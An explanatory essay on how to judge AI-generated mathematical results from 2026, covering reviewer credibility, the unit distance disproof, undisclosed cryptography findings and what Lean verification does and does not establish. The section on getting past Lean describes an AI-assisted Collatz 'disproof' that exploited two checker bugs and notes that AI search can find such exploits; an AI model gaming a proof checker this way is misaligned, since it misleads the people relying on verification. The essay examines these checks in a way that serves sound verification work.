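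The most direct way to reduce this doubt is to let outsiders confirm that the check took place. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the person who wrote the Xena post to look at the 13 million lines of code. His computer ran out of memory before Lean could process them all, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen the code run. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code ran on that.

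The same post shows why an outsider needs to look at what a check covered. About 290 of the theorems in OpenAI's October 2026 release came with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. But a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code should have assumed roughly a 13% chance that nobody had checked the main result by computer. Because the code is public, anyone with the skill can find out which papers are affected. Other readers benefit too, because a company that publishes its code can expect somebody to check it.

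### Counting the attempts

Suppose a company's model attempts 4,000 problems and 10% of its proofs are correct. The company's check passes 95% of the correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones, and the company announces every result that passes. It therefore announces 380 correct results and 180 wrong ones. Only about 68% of the announced results are correct, even though the check rejects 95% of wrong proofs, because the model produced nine times as many wrong proofs as correct ones.

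A second company uses the same check and also announces 560 results, but it attempted only 800 problems. The check could have passed at most 40 wrong proofs out of 800, so nearly all of the 560 must be correct. The 560 passes imply that about 578 of the 800 proofs, and 98% of the announced results, are correct. A reader who isn't told how many problems each company attempted can't tell the two apart.

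The number of tries at each problem matters too. If a model writes four different wrong proofs for a problem it can't solve, there is a 19% chance that at least one gets past a check with a 5% false pass rate. With a hundred wrong proofs, the chance is over 99%. Both figures assume that the check's mistakes on different proofs are independent. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the number of tries for its tests on open problems. It runs each model four times per problem and adds a solution to its headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

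Companies have been less consistent. When OpenAI released its ten results in August 2026, Willison (2026) remarked that there was no word on how many problems it had spent money on without solving. For the October release, OpenAI did publish the number of problems, about 4,000.

Even a published count needs explaining. In the screening of 700 Erdős problems, the researchers classified 13 as addressed, but Jiang and colleagues point out that this is not a success rate of about 2%. The AI seems to have found new solutions to five of the 13, and for the other eight it found solutions that were already in the literature. The 700 were also just the problems that a website listed as open, and nobody had separately confirmed that they all were open.

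### When trusting the system is reasonable

A reader who starts at 96% and hears of no check is as confident as the teacher who started at 20% and then heard about a strict one. The reader's starting confidence is rational if it comes from a checked record on similar problems. If auditors pick 300 of a system's proofs at random and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on proofs like those is below about 1%.

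The restriction to "proofs like those" matters. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. A few were famous problems that numerous papers had already addressed, and a record on the obscure problems is weak evidence about the famous ones.

Idrissi accepts that some AI systems may make fewer mistakes than humans on particular tasks, and that mathematicians should then change their practices. But he asks how anyone would know that a system was still reliable if people stopped checking it. He therefore wants independent audits to continue, both to find errors and to maintain the evidence that justifies trusting the system. For now, he is more suspicious of an argument from an AI than of one from a colleague whose work he knows.

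A check's track record can also be a reason to trust it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of the Riemann hypothesis, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, bet that the proof would stand. He acknowledged that Lean's kernel has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1. But so far no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had.

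The first half of that comparison would be weak evidence alone, because a very good model would have few retractions even if Ames were the reviewer. The retractions among results without certificates show that AI systems were producing some wrong proofs, which makes it more likely that the Lean check was catching others. The comparison is imperfect because people may look harder for mistakes in papers that no computer has checked.

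### Where the model is too simple

The teacher has to estimate a prior such as 20% from a set of past results, and different sets can give very different answers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the October release reported results on 372 of the 4,000 problems, or about 9%, compared with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. These rates measure how often problems were solved, not how often the results were right, but they show how much a record can depend on which problems a company chose. A reader who isn't sure of her prior can try several, as in the table above. If her belief after the check is at least 83% with every prior she tries, the choice doesn't matter much. If it ranges from 20% to 83% depending on the prior, she needs a better check.

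The formula also treats the prior and the false pass rate as separate numbers, although the system's mistakes affect both. A reviewer may have learned to spot the mistakes that students and colleagues make, but Idrissi finds that an AI can surround a single mistake, such as an extra assumption introduced halfway through, with a lot of sensible mathematics, and that finding it takes real expertise. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder to find. The teacher's prior should then go up, but so should her estimate of the false pass rate, and the two changes could cancel out.

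A wrong proof can also have a true conclusion, as Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem did. If the teacher is 54% sure of a proof but thinks there is a 70% chance that the theorem is true even if the proof fails, she should be 86% sure of the theorem. So when most specialists already believed a conjecture, confidence that it is true is little reason to think the AI has proved it.

Finally, results can be partly right. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* mentions one problem where two of the three parts are settled, and another where only a variant is, and counts both as still open. A reader could count any of these as a success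 or a failure, and her estimate of the model's record would depend on her choice. She can avoid some of this ambiguity by asking about a precise statement, such as "the theorem holds for every map" or "the theorem holds for maps with fewer than fifty regions". The first statement implies the second, so she should never be more confident of the first, and a repaired proof might prove only the second.

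## Named, unnamed and absent human reviewers

To use the formula, the schoolteacher has to estimate how often a reviewer passes wrong proofs and how likely it is that the review was a formality. Announcements almost never include either number, but knowing the reviewer's name can help her estimate both.

Naming a reviewer lets readers look up her competence, judge her independence and ask her questions. It also puts her reputation at stake. In the doughnut example, the teacher can look up Hartley's papers on colouring problems and find out whether Hartley is on the company's payroll or has spent ten years writing papers with Novak. If Hartley approves a proof that turns out to be wrong, her colleagues will hear about it, so she has a reason to read carefully and to decline if she doesn't have time.

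Unnamed reviewers can be just as good as named ones. A journal's anonymous referees answer to an editor, who can stop using a careless one. When a company mentions unnamed experts, as OpenAI did with its First Proof submissions, there is no editor, and the company itself picks the experts, reads their reports and decides how much to publish.

Being named in an announcement doesn't make someone a reviewer, either. Suppose the company with the doughnut proof truthfully announces that it shared the proof with leading experts, and names three. It quotes the first, a famous geometer, calling the theorem a landmark. His endorsement is good evidence that the theorem matters if it is true. The second rewrote the introduction and two of the lemmas. She may know the argument better than Hartley does, but it is now partly hers and she would like it to be right. The third received the file by email and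 read only the abstract.

### The unit distance disproof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced along a line give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. A cleverly rescaled grid gives

$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, for some fixed $\delta > 0$ and infinitely many values of $n$.

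OpenAI wrote that "a group of external mathematicians" had checked the proof, but not who had read what. More detail is in the companion paper that went with the announcement. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shorter version of the proof, which they describe as human-verified. Each of the nine authors also contributes a signed note, and the notes show how differently they were involved:

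| Mathematician | Earlier contact with the problem | What the note or the paper reports |
|---|---|---|
| Noga Alon | Heard Erdős lecture on it and has published on a related version | Calls the result an outstanding achievement; describes no checking of his own |
| Thomas Bloom | Put it on his list of top ten Erdős problems a month earlier | Calls the model's original proof completely valid |
| Timothy Gowers | Had thought about it a little | Lacks the background for a detailed assessment |
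| Daniel Litt | Knew the statement but little of the history | Checked the proof at OpenAI's request and was soon convinced |
| Will Sawin | Doesn't mention any | Found a simplification after reading the proof |
| Arul Shankar | None | Found the proof clean and discusses the model's recorded reasoning |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Had briefly tried to build a counterexample | Would accept the paper for any journal |
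| Victor Wang | Had heard lectures on it | Describes the verification as relatively smooth |
| Melanie Matchett Wood | None | Finds the argument beautiful but its references inadequate |

All nine signed the rewritten proof, so a mistake in it would embarrass them all. But they were not nine independent checks of the model's work. Gowers says he could not have judged the details, and only Litt describes being asked to check correctness. They also heard about the result from OpenAI, in an email that Gowers says went to him and the other authors.

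The reviewers' earlier contact with the problem is a poor guide to who could check the proof, which relies on algebraic number theory. Erdős's grid is built from the numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of $-1$. The model replaced these with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. If such a system contains many numbers of size 1, shifting a patch of points by any of them moves every point exactly one unit, and enough of the points land on other points of the patch. A counting argument shows that suitable systems contain many such numbers. The proof uses infinite class field towers to show that suitable systems exist.

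Two OpenAI employees, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, approached Litt because he knew about these towers. A reader who looks up Alon, a leading combinatorialist, learns that the problem was important. To judge whether the proof holds, it is more useful to look up Litt, although he had hardly worked on the problem.

The nine rewrote the proof as well as reading it. The model's version needed a large number of primes with a special property, and Sawin realised that one would do. The rewritten proof also uses a different and slightly simpler type of tower. Changes like these are hard to make without understanding what each part of an argument is for, so rewriting can be a more demanding check than reading. It also gives the theorem some protection against mistakes in the model's version, since the two proofs differ in places.

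Later work also gives some reason to trust the disproof, because mathematicians who build on a result put their own papers at risk if it is wrong. The simple version in the companion paper beats an exponent of 1 by only about $6 \times 10^{-38}$. Sawin raised the improvement to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). He, Bloom and two others then wrote *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), which OpenAI lists among the research that followed from the disproof.

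Bloom's name carries extra weight because he had publicly criticised OpenAI in October 2025 over its claims about other Erdős problems, so readers had little reason to expect leniency. His opinion that this problem was important can't have been a favour to OpenAI either, because he had included it in the top ten he published in April. He also qualified his praise. His surprise faded slightly when he learned that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, and further when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own construction.

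The press was less careful with the names. Noqta's *OpenAI Reasoning Model Disproves 80-Year-Old Erdős Math Conjecture* (2026), on a small news site, describes a proof "verified by four leading mathematicians, including Fields medalist Tim Gowers". But Gowers begins his note by explaining why he can't assess the proof in detail. The number may come from OpenAI's page, which has a panel of four quotations from mathematicians. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports more accurately that OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access and published their reactions. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years* likewise quotes Litt and Alon commenting on the result.

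Gowers writes that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* and he had been asked for a quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance. Journals usually ask for quick opinions before detailed refereeing, to learn whether a paper would be important enough if it were correct. The rest of his note is about what AI can and can't do, so his standing mostly supports the system, while Litt's and Sawin's support the result.

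After discussing the proof, OpenAI turned to biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine, and to its plans for automated research. The companion paper doesn't review those plans, and Litt's knowledge of class field towers is no reason to be more confident in them. Wood was worried about a narrower inference of the same kind, and pointed out that this one success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

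### Ten results and no outside reviewer

When OpenAI accepted responsibility for its ten August results without naming an outside reviewer, it put its own reputation at stake, and people knew where to complain. But they couldn't judge the competence of unnamed staff, and a company that checks its own results isn't independent.

OpenAI said it left human names off the proofs because claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of human intellectual work. It also published the model's narration of its thinking for each solution and asked mathematicians to put the results in context.

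This is a reasonable argument about authors, but it doesn't apply to reviewers. OpenAI could have named people who had checked the manuscripts without crediting them with the ideas, much as it had done in May. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, noted that the unit distance paper had no human co-authors, but could still report that Lijie Chen had used the model and that Sellke and Sawhney had verified the proof. Those two weren't independent of OpenAI, but mathematicians at least knew whom to ask.

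Within days of the August release, specialists objected to two of the most exciting results. OpenAI had first announced that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", but the specialists knew of progress. They did not dispute the theorems, according to Howlett in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

One of the two results improves the best upper bound on how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University recognised its central argument, which he and a collaborator had published in 2016 but OpenAI's paper presented as its own. The other result shows that there is a group that is not sofic, which means roughly that simpler groups cannot approximate it well. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge was stunned by this result until he read the proof as he would a human's.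 He and his colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

Miller believes OpenAI is deliberately ignoring earlier work, and calls this research misconduct. But Fournier-Facio thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas correctly, and blames a publicity department that wants to sound as impressive as possible. OpenAI later corrected the sentence about a decade without progress. A missing citation doesn't show that anyone omitted it on purpose, because a model can reproduce an argument from its training data without anyone at the company recognising it. But OpenAI was responsible for what it told the public about the history of these problems, and it could have asked somebody who knew that history.

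Much the same problem had caused far less trouble in May. Wood complained that the model's paper didn't properly cite a history of closely related ideas. She added that mathematicians would assume a human author who left out such work hadn't known about it, but that ChatGPT is in some sense familiar with all of it. She and her colleagues had seen the proof before the announcement, so their companion paper could trace the ideas to earlier mathematicians, and readers had that history from the first day.

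Because the theorems had Lean proofs, the lack of outside reviewers in August had little effect on whether readers should believe them. It mattered more for judging whether the ideas were new, and therefore how much ingenuity to credit to the system. A reviewer didn't have to be famous to help with that, and for the ball-packing result, someone who had read Miller's paper would have been enough.

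### A 940-page draft and one reader

On 20 November 2026, a few hours after Levent Alpöge announced Anthropic's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a second claimed proof of a version of it appeared, by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for twelve years without AI. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the 940-page draft on the blog for his algebraic geometry course.

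In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) called the draft a "proposed proof" and said it was "so far looking good". The Stanford number theorist Brian Conrad had studied it closely for months, and Masullo was still incorporating Conrad's feedback. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year, polish the writing and show it to enough people before announcing anything. Vakil, who was about to chair an hours-long meeting, asked readers to check the draft quickly and fill any small gaps.

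Vakil doesn't claim to have reviewed the proof. He writes that he has "great faith in Brian's judgement", so a reader who trusted the draft because of Vakil was trusting Conrad at second hand, before Conrad had finished his review. About two hours later, theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on the social network Mathstodon, described the draft as a very serious attempt that had been under review and "has been holding up", and contrasted it with the "inscrutable" product of proprietary technology. This is close to Vakil's wording but omits "so far". Il Post (2026) kept the uncertainty in its headline, *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* ("There is another mathematician who might have proved the Riemann hypothesis").

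The draft is difficult to check, partly because of its length. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, outlines the argument. In 1998 Alain Connes found a formula that connects prime numbers with the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis, but it worked for only finitely many primes at a time. Masullo tries to extend it to all primes. He then measures functions in an unusually coarse way, so that only zeros within a narrow strip around the critical line affect the formula. By making the strip as narrow as he likes, he concludes that every zero is on the line. A subtle error in the extension or the coarse measurement could undo the proof, even if hundreds of other pages were correct.

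Readers soon reported problems. 凤凰网's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), a report on the same site, says AI first helped find errors within eight hours. It adds that Masullo and Conrad already knew of scattered gaps and had hoped to spend another year closing them. According to Prokerala's *Mathematicians claim proof of 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis using AI, human methods* (2026), several mathematicians used different AI models to find problems, and Vakil agreed that Masullo would have to resolve them before anyone could accept the proof. Number 10's blog post *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which relays a *Scientific American* article, says Conrad described the manuscript as "undergoing major revision".

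An unfinished review can't support much belief, which doesn't make Conrad a bad reviewer. Suppose the schoolteacher gives a draft like this a 10% chance of being right. Halfway through, a careful reviewer would say "so far so good" about 90% of correct drafts, but also about half of the wrong ones, because many fatal errors only show up later. Hearing "so far so good" should therefore raise her estimate to 17%. If the same reviewer finished, approving 90% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones, an approval would raise it to 50%.

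The case also shows that a reviewer's name matters much less for an objection than for an approval. If a stranger using a chatbot writes that a lemma on page 400 fails, Conrad can check that page, whoever the stranger is. But confirming the same stranger's claim that all 940 pages are correct would require reading them all.

Anthropic's proof also had a named outside examiner, and his report was easier to use because readers could tell what his confidence was based on and what might still change it. The first of the two Chinese articles quotes the examiner, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who put the chance of an error at about zero. He listed the computer checks that were complete and said that one, an official test against tampering, was still to come.

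### Findings that only the checkers have seen

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secret. Researchers at the two companies had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies didn't identify the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

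Publishing the attack could help criminals and hostile governments, which is a good reason to withhold it. But withholding it leaves the public with no proof to read or code to run. For now, everyone without access has to rely on the people who have it.

The most informative of these is Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. Naming him provides most of what naming a reviewer can, because his job and record are public, his agency would lose credibility if he were wrong, and journalists could question him.

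Whitehouse's independence is harder to judge. The agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about who had made it to the US National Security Agency (NSA). In Martin's account, he doesn't explain whether British cryptographers tested the mathematics or accepted an American assessment. His confirmation is a second check only if they tested it. Otherwise he was repeating the American assessment, and his agreement should barely change anyone's belief.

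It is also unclear how far the two companies' findings confirm each other, because they write that they found weaknesses "separately" but don't say that the weaknesses are the same. If both had found the same flaw in different ways, that would be strong evidence.

There is still good evidence that some real weakness exists. Agencies in two countries have publicly committed themselves to the claim, and specialists there would eventually notice if it were empty. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to *post-quantum* cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. This is stronger evidence than a press release, where companies can easily exaggerate, because rebuilding their own security early takes money and staff time.

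It is much less certain how serious the weakness is. The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026) reported that on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat". The same day, in a separate statement with two other US bodies, the NSA said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain hasn't changed its timetable, which gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, passes on an Axios report of what the companies had told the agency in private. These accounts could all be true, but someone who had read only the NSA's own statement would be far more frightened than someone who had read only the joint one.

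Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that neither the companies nor the US government had explained whether the flaws weaken some mathematical assumptions or break the standards completely. Without that explanation, people speculated, and some feared that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe cybersecurity experts struggling to work out how severe the threat was, while Bitcoin plunged and shares in security companies soared. The most quotable reassurance, that bank accounts were not being drained and nobody needed to hoard food, came from a US official whom they don't name, so readers can't look up what that official knows about cryptography.

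In the same week, on 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two post-quantum methods. Because the papers were public, independent cryptographers whom the company hadn't chosen could study them, and within a few days they concluded that the attack wasn't practical. Outsiders can't yet judge the severity of the secret findings.

The joint statement names one eminent researcher, Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The companies cite her in support of a policy they favour, for the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They don't claim that she has seen the findings, but a reader in a hurry could easily take her name as support for the discovery.

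Some outside checks are possible even when the details stay secret. A company with a practical attack could ask a sceptical cryptographer to create a secret key, then recover the key without revealing how. This test wouldn't work for a weakness that is real but impractical to exploit today, which may be the situation here. The companies could instead let a few cryptographers examine the mathematics in confidence and say publicly what they had seen and how serious they thought it was. Readers would still be taking someone's word, but they would have more information than they do now for deciding whom to believe.

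### When a famous name replaces scrutiny

Names can also make readers less careful. Noqta told its readers that a Fields medallist had verified a proof, though he had said he couldn't assess it in detail. Even a Fields medallist can be misled when he has only someone's word to go on and nothing to apply his expertise to. Gowers first heard about the unit distance result on a video call with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, and misunderstood him to mean that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting his view of the world and wondering whether mathematicians might soon be obsolete. The next morning he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it.

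A reviewer's reputation is also at stake only to the extent that they have said something that could turn out to be false. If Litt's "correct" had been wrong, the mistake would have been obvious, whereas Vakil's "so far looking good" could hardly have been wrong, whatever happened to the draft. People with a lot to lose have a reason to prefer cautious claims like Vakil's, so very famous reviewers may be very cautious, and headline writers tend to report their names without the caution.

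Companies can also choose which names to publish. Suppose a company sends a proof to five independent reviewers, each of whom passes 95% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones. If at least two approve, it names two of them and doesn't mention the others. A wrong proof has a 26% chance of getting at least two approvals, while a correct one almost always does. The schoolteacher, who was 20% confident that the proof was correct, should therefore be only 49% confident after reading the two names. If the company had asked only those two reviewers and both had approved, she should have been 85% confident. Both reviewers are real and did honest work, but she also needs to know how many others the company asked.

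Publishing reviewers' names does not always make them more honest. A young mathematician may not want to publicly reject the work of a company that could offer her a job or free access to its models. Journals keep referees anonymous partly so that they can be blunt. An anonymous reviewer who answers to an independent editor may be worth more than a named one who answers to the author, especially when the report is negative.

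A more practical problem is the shortage of experts. Wang says verifying the unit distance proof went relatively smoothly because a complete argument fits in a few pages for readers with a semester or two of graduate number theory. He thinks the participants might have been less willing to spend time on the details if it had been a bit longer. That effort involved nine mathematicians and one famous problem. Reviewing the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release would take nearly 28 person-years if each manuscript needed two reviewers for only a week.

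Famous problems will probably get most of the attention, and named reviewers will be rarest for the obscure results that readers are least able to judge in other ways. Wood expects the pressure to grow. She writes that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince humans that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and she doesn't think mathematicians are prepared enough.

AI can save reviewers some of this work, as it did for the readers who found problems in Masullo's draft within hours. But those readers could stop as soon as they found a serious gap. Conrad had already spent months on the draft, and anyone who wants to vouch for a revised version will have to go through all of it.

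## What it means that a proof was checked by computer

A computer can go through 17 million lines of formal proof without skipping the dull parts, which no human reviewer would do. Companies now often announce that a proof "was checked in Lean", but the phrase leaves open what the check covered. On 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, listed four questions to ask about such a claim:

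1. Does the formal statement say what the informal one says?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard had AI-generated code in mind. For many of the papers in OpenAI's October release, nobody had yet answered all four questions. He had no particular reason to expect a failure, but people hadn't run the tests.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

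Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because it allows zero, so nobody could prove it in Lean. But a student could prove the opposite, that the equation has a solution, just by giving $a = b = c = 0$ and $n = 3$. The kernel would correctly accept her proof. If she named her theorem "Fermat's Last Theorem is false", a newspaper could truthfully report that a computer had checked the proof, even though the real theorem excludes zero.

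A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this quickly, since the statement is only two lines long. Other statements are much longer, because Mathlib, Lean's shared library, doesn't yet contain the definitions they need. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code.

Xena describes a harder case, in which the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry, which are several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

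A completed proof is some evidence that the definitions in it are right. If somebody had mistyped the definition of a sporadic group, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The classification would then be false, and the system couldn't have proved it. But this only catches mistakes that make a statement false. If the definition of "simple group" accidentally left out the difficult cases, the theorem would be easier to prove.

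Sometimes the code and the paper prove different things. In about 38 of the roughly 290 October papers, the Lean code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formal versions were unfinished when the company decided to go ahead. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is instead the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers an impressive achievement. A reader who sees "Lech's conjecture" and "Lean" on the same page could easily assume that a computer had checked the conjecture.

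### Getting past Lean without a proof

Compiling the code means having Lean process all of it and report any errors. AI-generated code can in theory delete the files of whoever runs it, so Buzzard put Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, a closed-off part of his computer. Compiling a proof doesn't require understanding it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the formal proofs in OpenAI's October release and checking that they were internally consistent. He published his tools and results, and says he didn't understand any of the proofs.

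Code can compile without proving what it seems to prove. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists several ways this can happen. An author can write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof. Lean's editor shows blue check marks beside an accepted theorem, even if it relies on an earlier theorem that ends in `sorry`. An author can also add axioms, and someone who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can then prove it in one line. A simple command reveals both problems by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. A genuine proof normally needs only Lean's three standard axioms.

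The strictest check in the manual uses a program called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a "challenge" file, which contains the theorem's statement but no proof. Comparator then tests whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement, using the same definitions. This catches an author who has changed what a symbol stands for. Comparator also builds the code in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data, so no program hidden in the code can interfere with the rest of the check.

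The manual recommends comparator for any proof that may be malicious, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. Most AI-generated proofs are probably honest attempts, but an AI system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it could stumble on a trick instead of a proof. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) reported a bug outside the kernel that made Lean show its blue check marks beside a very short, nonsensical proof of the theorem.

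### A false disproof that passed two checkers

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it, but it was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, so anyone with a proof of `False` can prove the Collatz conjecture, its opposite or anything else.

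In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains what went wrong. Lean users can define new types of object, and a definition can include parameters that nothing else in it uses. When the kernel processed certain nested definitions, it dropped these unused parameters before checking them. An author could therefore hide a meaningless expression in one and use it to derive a contradiction. Lean's usual front end would have caught the expression, but a program can send a definition straight to the kernel. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

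The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but that version had an unrelated one, which its developers had just fixed. The disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

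An honest mistake would be very unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs at once, but an AI system that searches for weaknesses can find one in each program and combine them. A checker's record with honest authors may therefore make it look safer than it is. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has seen AI agents try to exploit Lean bugs only when someone explicitly asked them to. That is reassuring about the proofs so far, although the bugs were real and AI had become very good at finding them.

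Lawrence Paulson, who created the older proof assistant Isabelle, questioned whether independent checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares them to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere, but that doesn't work when the first car breaks down. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

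Two days later, de Moura had some evidence that a second checker helps. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more programming mistakes in Lean's kernel. He found several, and nanoda caught all of them. A second checker can therefore protect against some mistakes in the kernel, provided that users keep it up to date.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

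A more thorough solution is to prove that a checker can't accept a false proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes two checkers with such proofs that came with Lean in October 2026. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and its proof of correctness under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, set theory contains objects that behave as they describe. Since no object can make "False" true, con-leche can't accept a proof of "False".

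A correct program can still run incorrectly if the compiler, the software that translates it into machine instructions, has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A bug in Lean's compiler could affect con-leche, but the same bug is very unlikely to exist in Rust's. Users can now run a proof through the official kernel and four others with one command.

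There is a circularity here, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. If that kernel had another bug, it might have accepted a flawed proof of con-leche's correctness. But for a false theorem to get past both checkers, the flawed proof would have to depend on that bug, and con-leche would have to be wrong in a way that let that theorem through. This is much less likely than a single bug in a single kernel.

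Con-leche's proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. Few mathematicians would object, because they assume the same in most of their own work. As Hales explains, a 1997 paper by B. Werner showed how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and how to translate back if set theory includes some additional very large sets. Even with all these programs, somebody has to write the correct statement in the challenge file.

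### The Riemann hypothesis, checked in public

When Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, readers had good reasons to doubt it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that every year people claim to have proved it, and almost all of them are wrong. *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* (Zador) reports that five weeks earlier Terence Tao had said on a podcast that AI still couldn't get anywhere with the problem, and that humans and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge is a serious number theorist, but he works for Anthropic, which made the model he used and had just sold shares to the public.

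Alpöge obtained the result on Monday 16 November. On Friday morning he posted a four-page note on his personal website, in which he said he believed that he and Claude had found a proof, and called the timing "horrible". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that his attempts to get readable text out of Claude produced more than 250,000 pages. He considered this text unfit to publish and released only the roughly 17 million lines of Lean code.

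Readers of the note had little besides Alpöge's word to rely on, but they could test the code. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled it, and then Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University did too. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that others then used independent versions of Lean to rule out a bug, and that comparator was still running when Quanta Magazine described these checks later that day.

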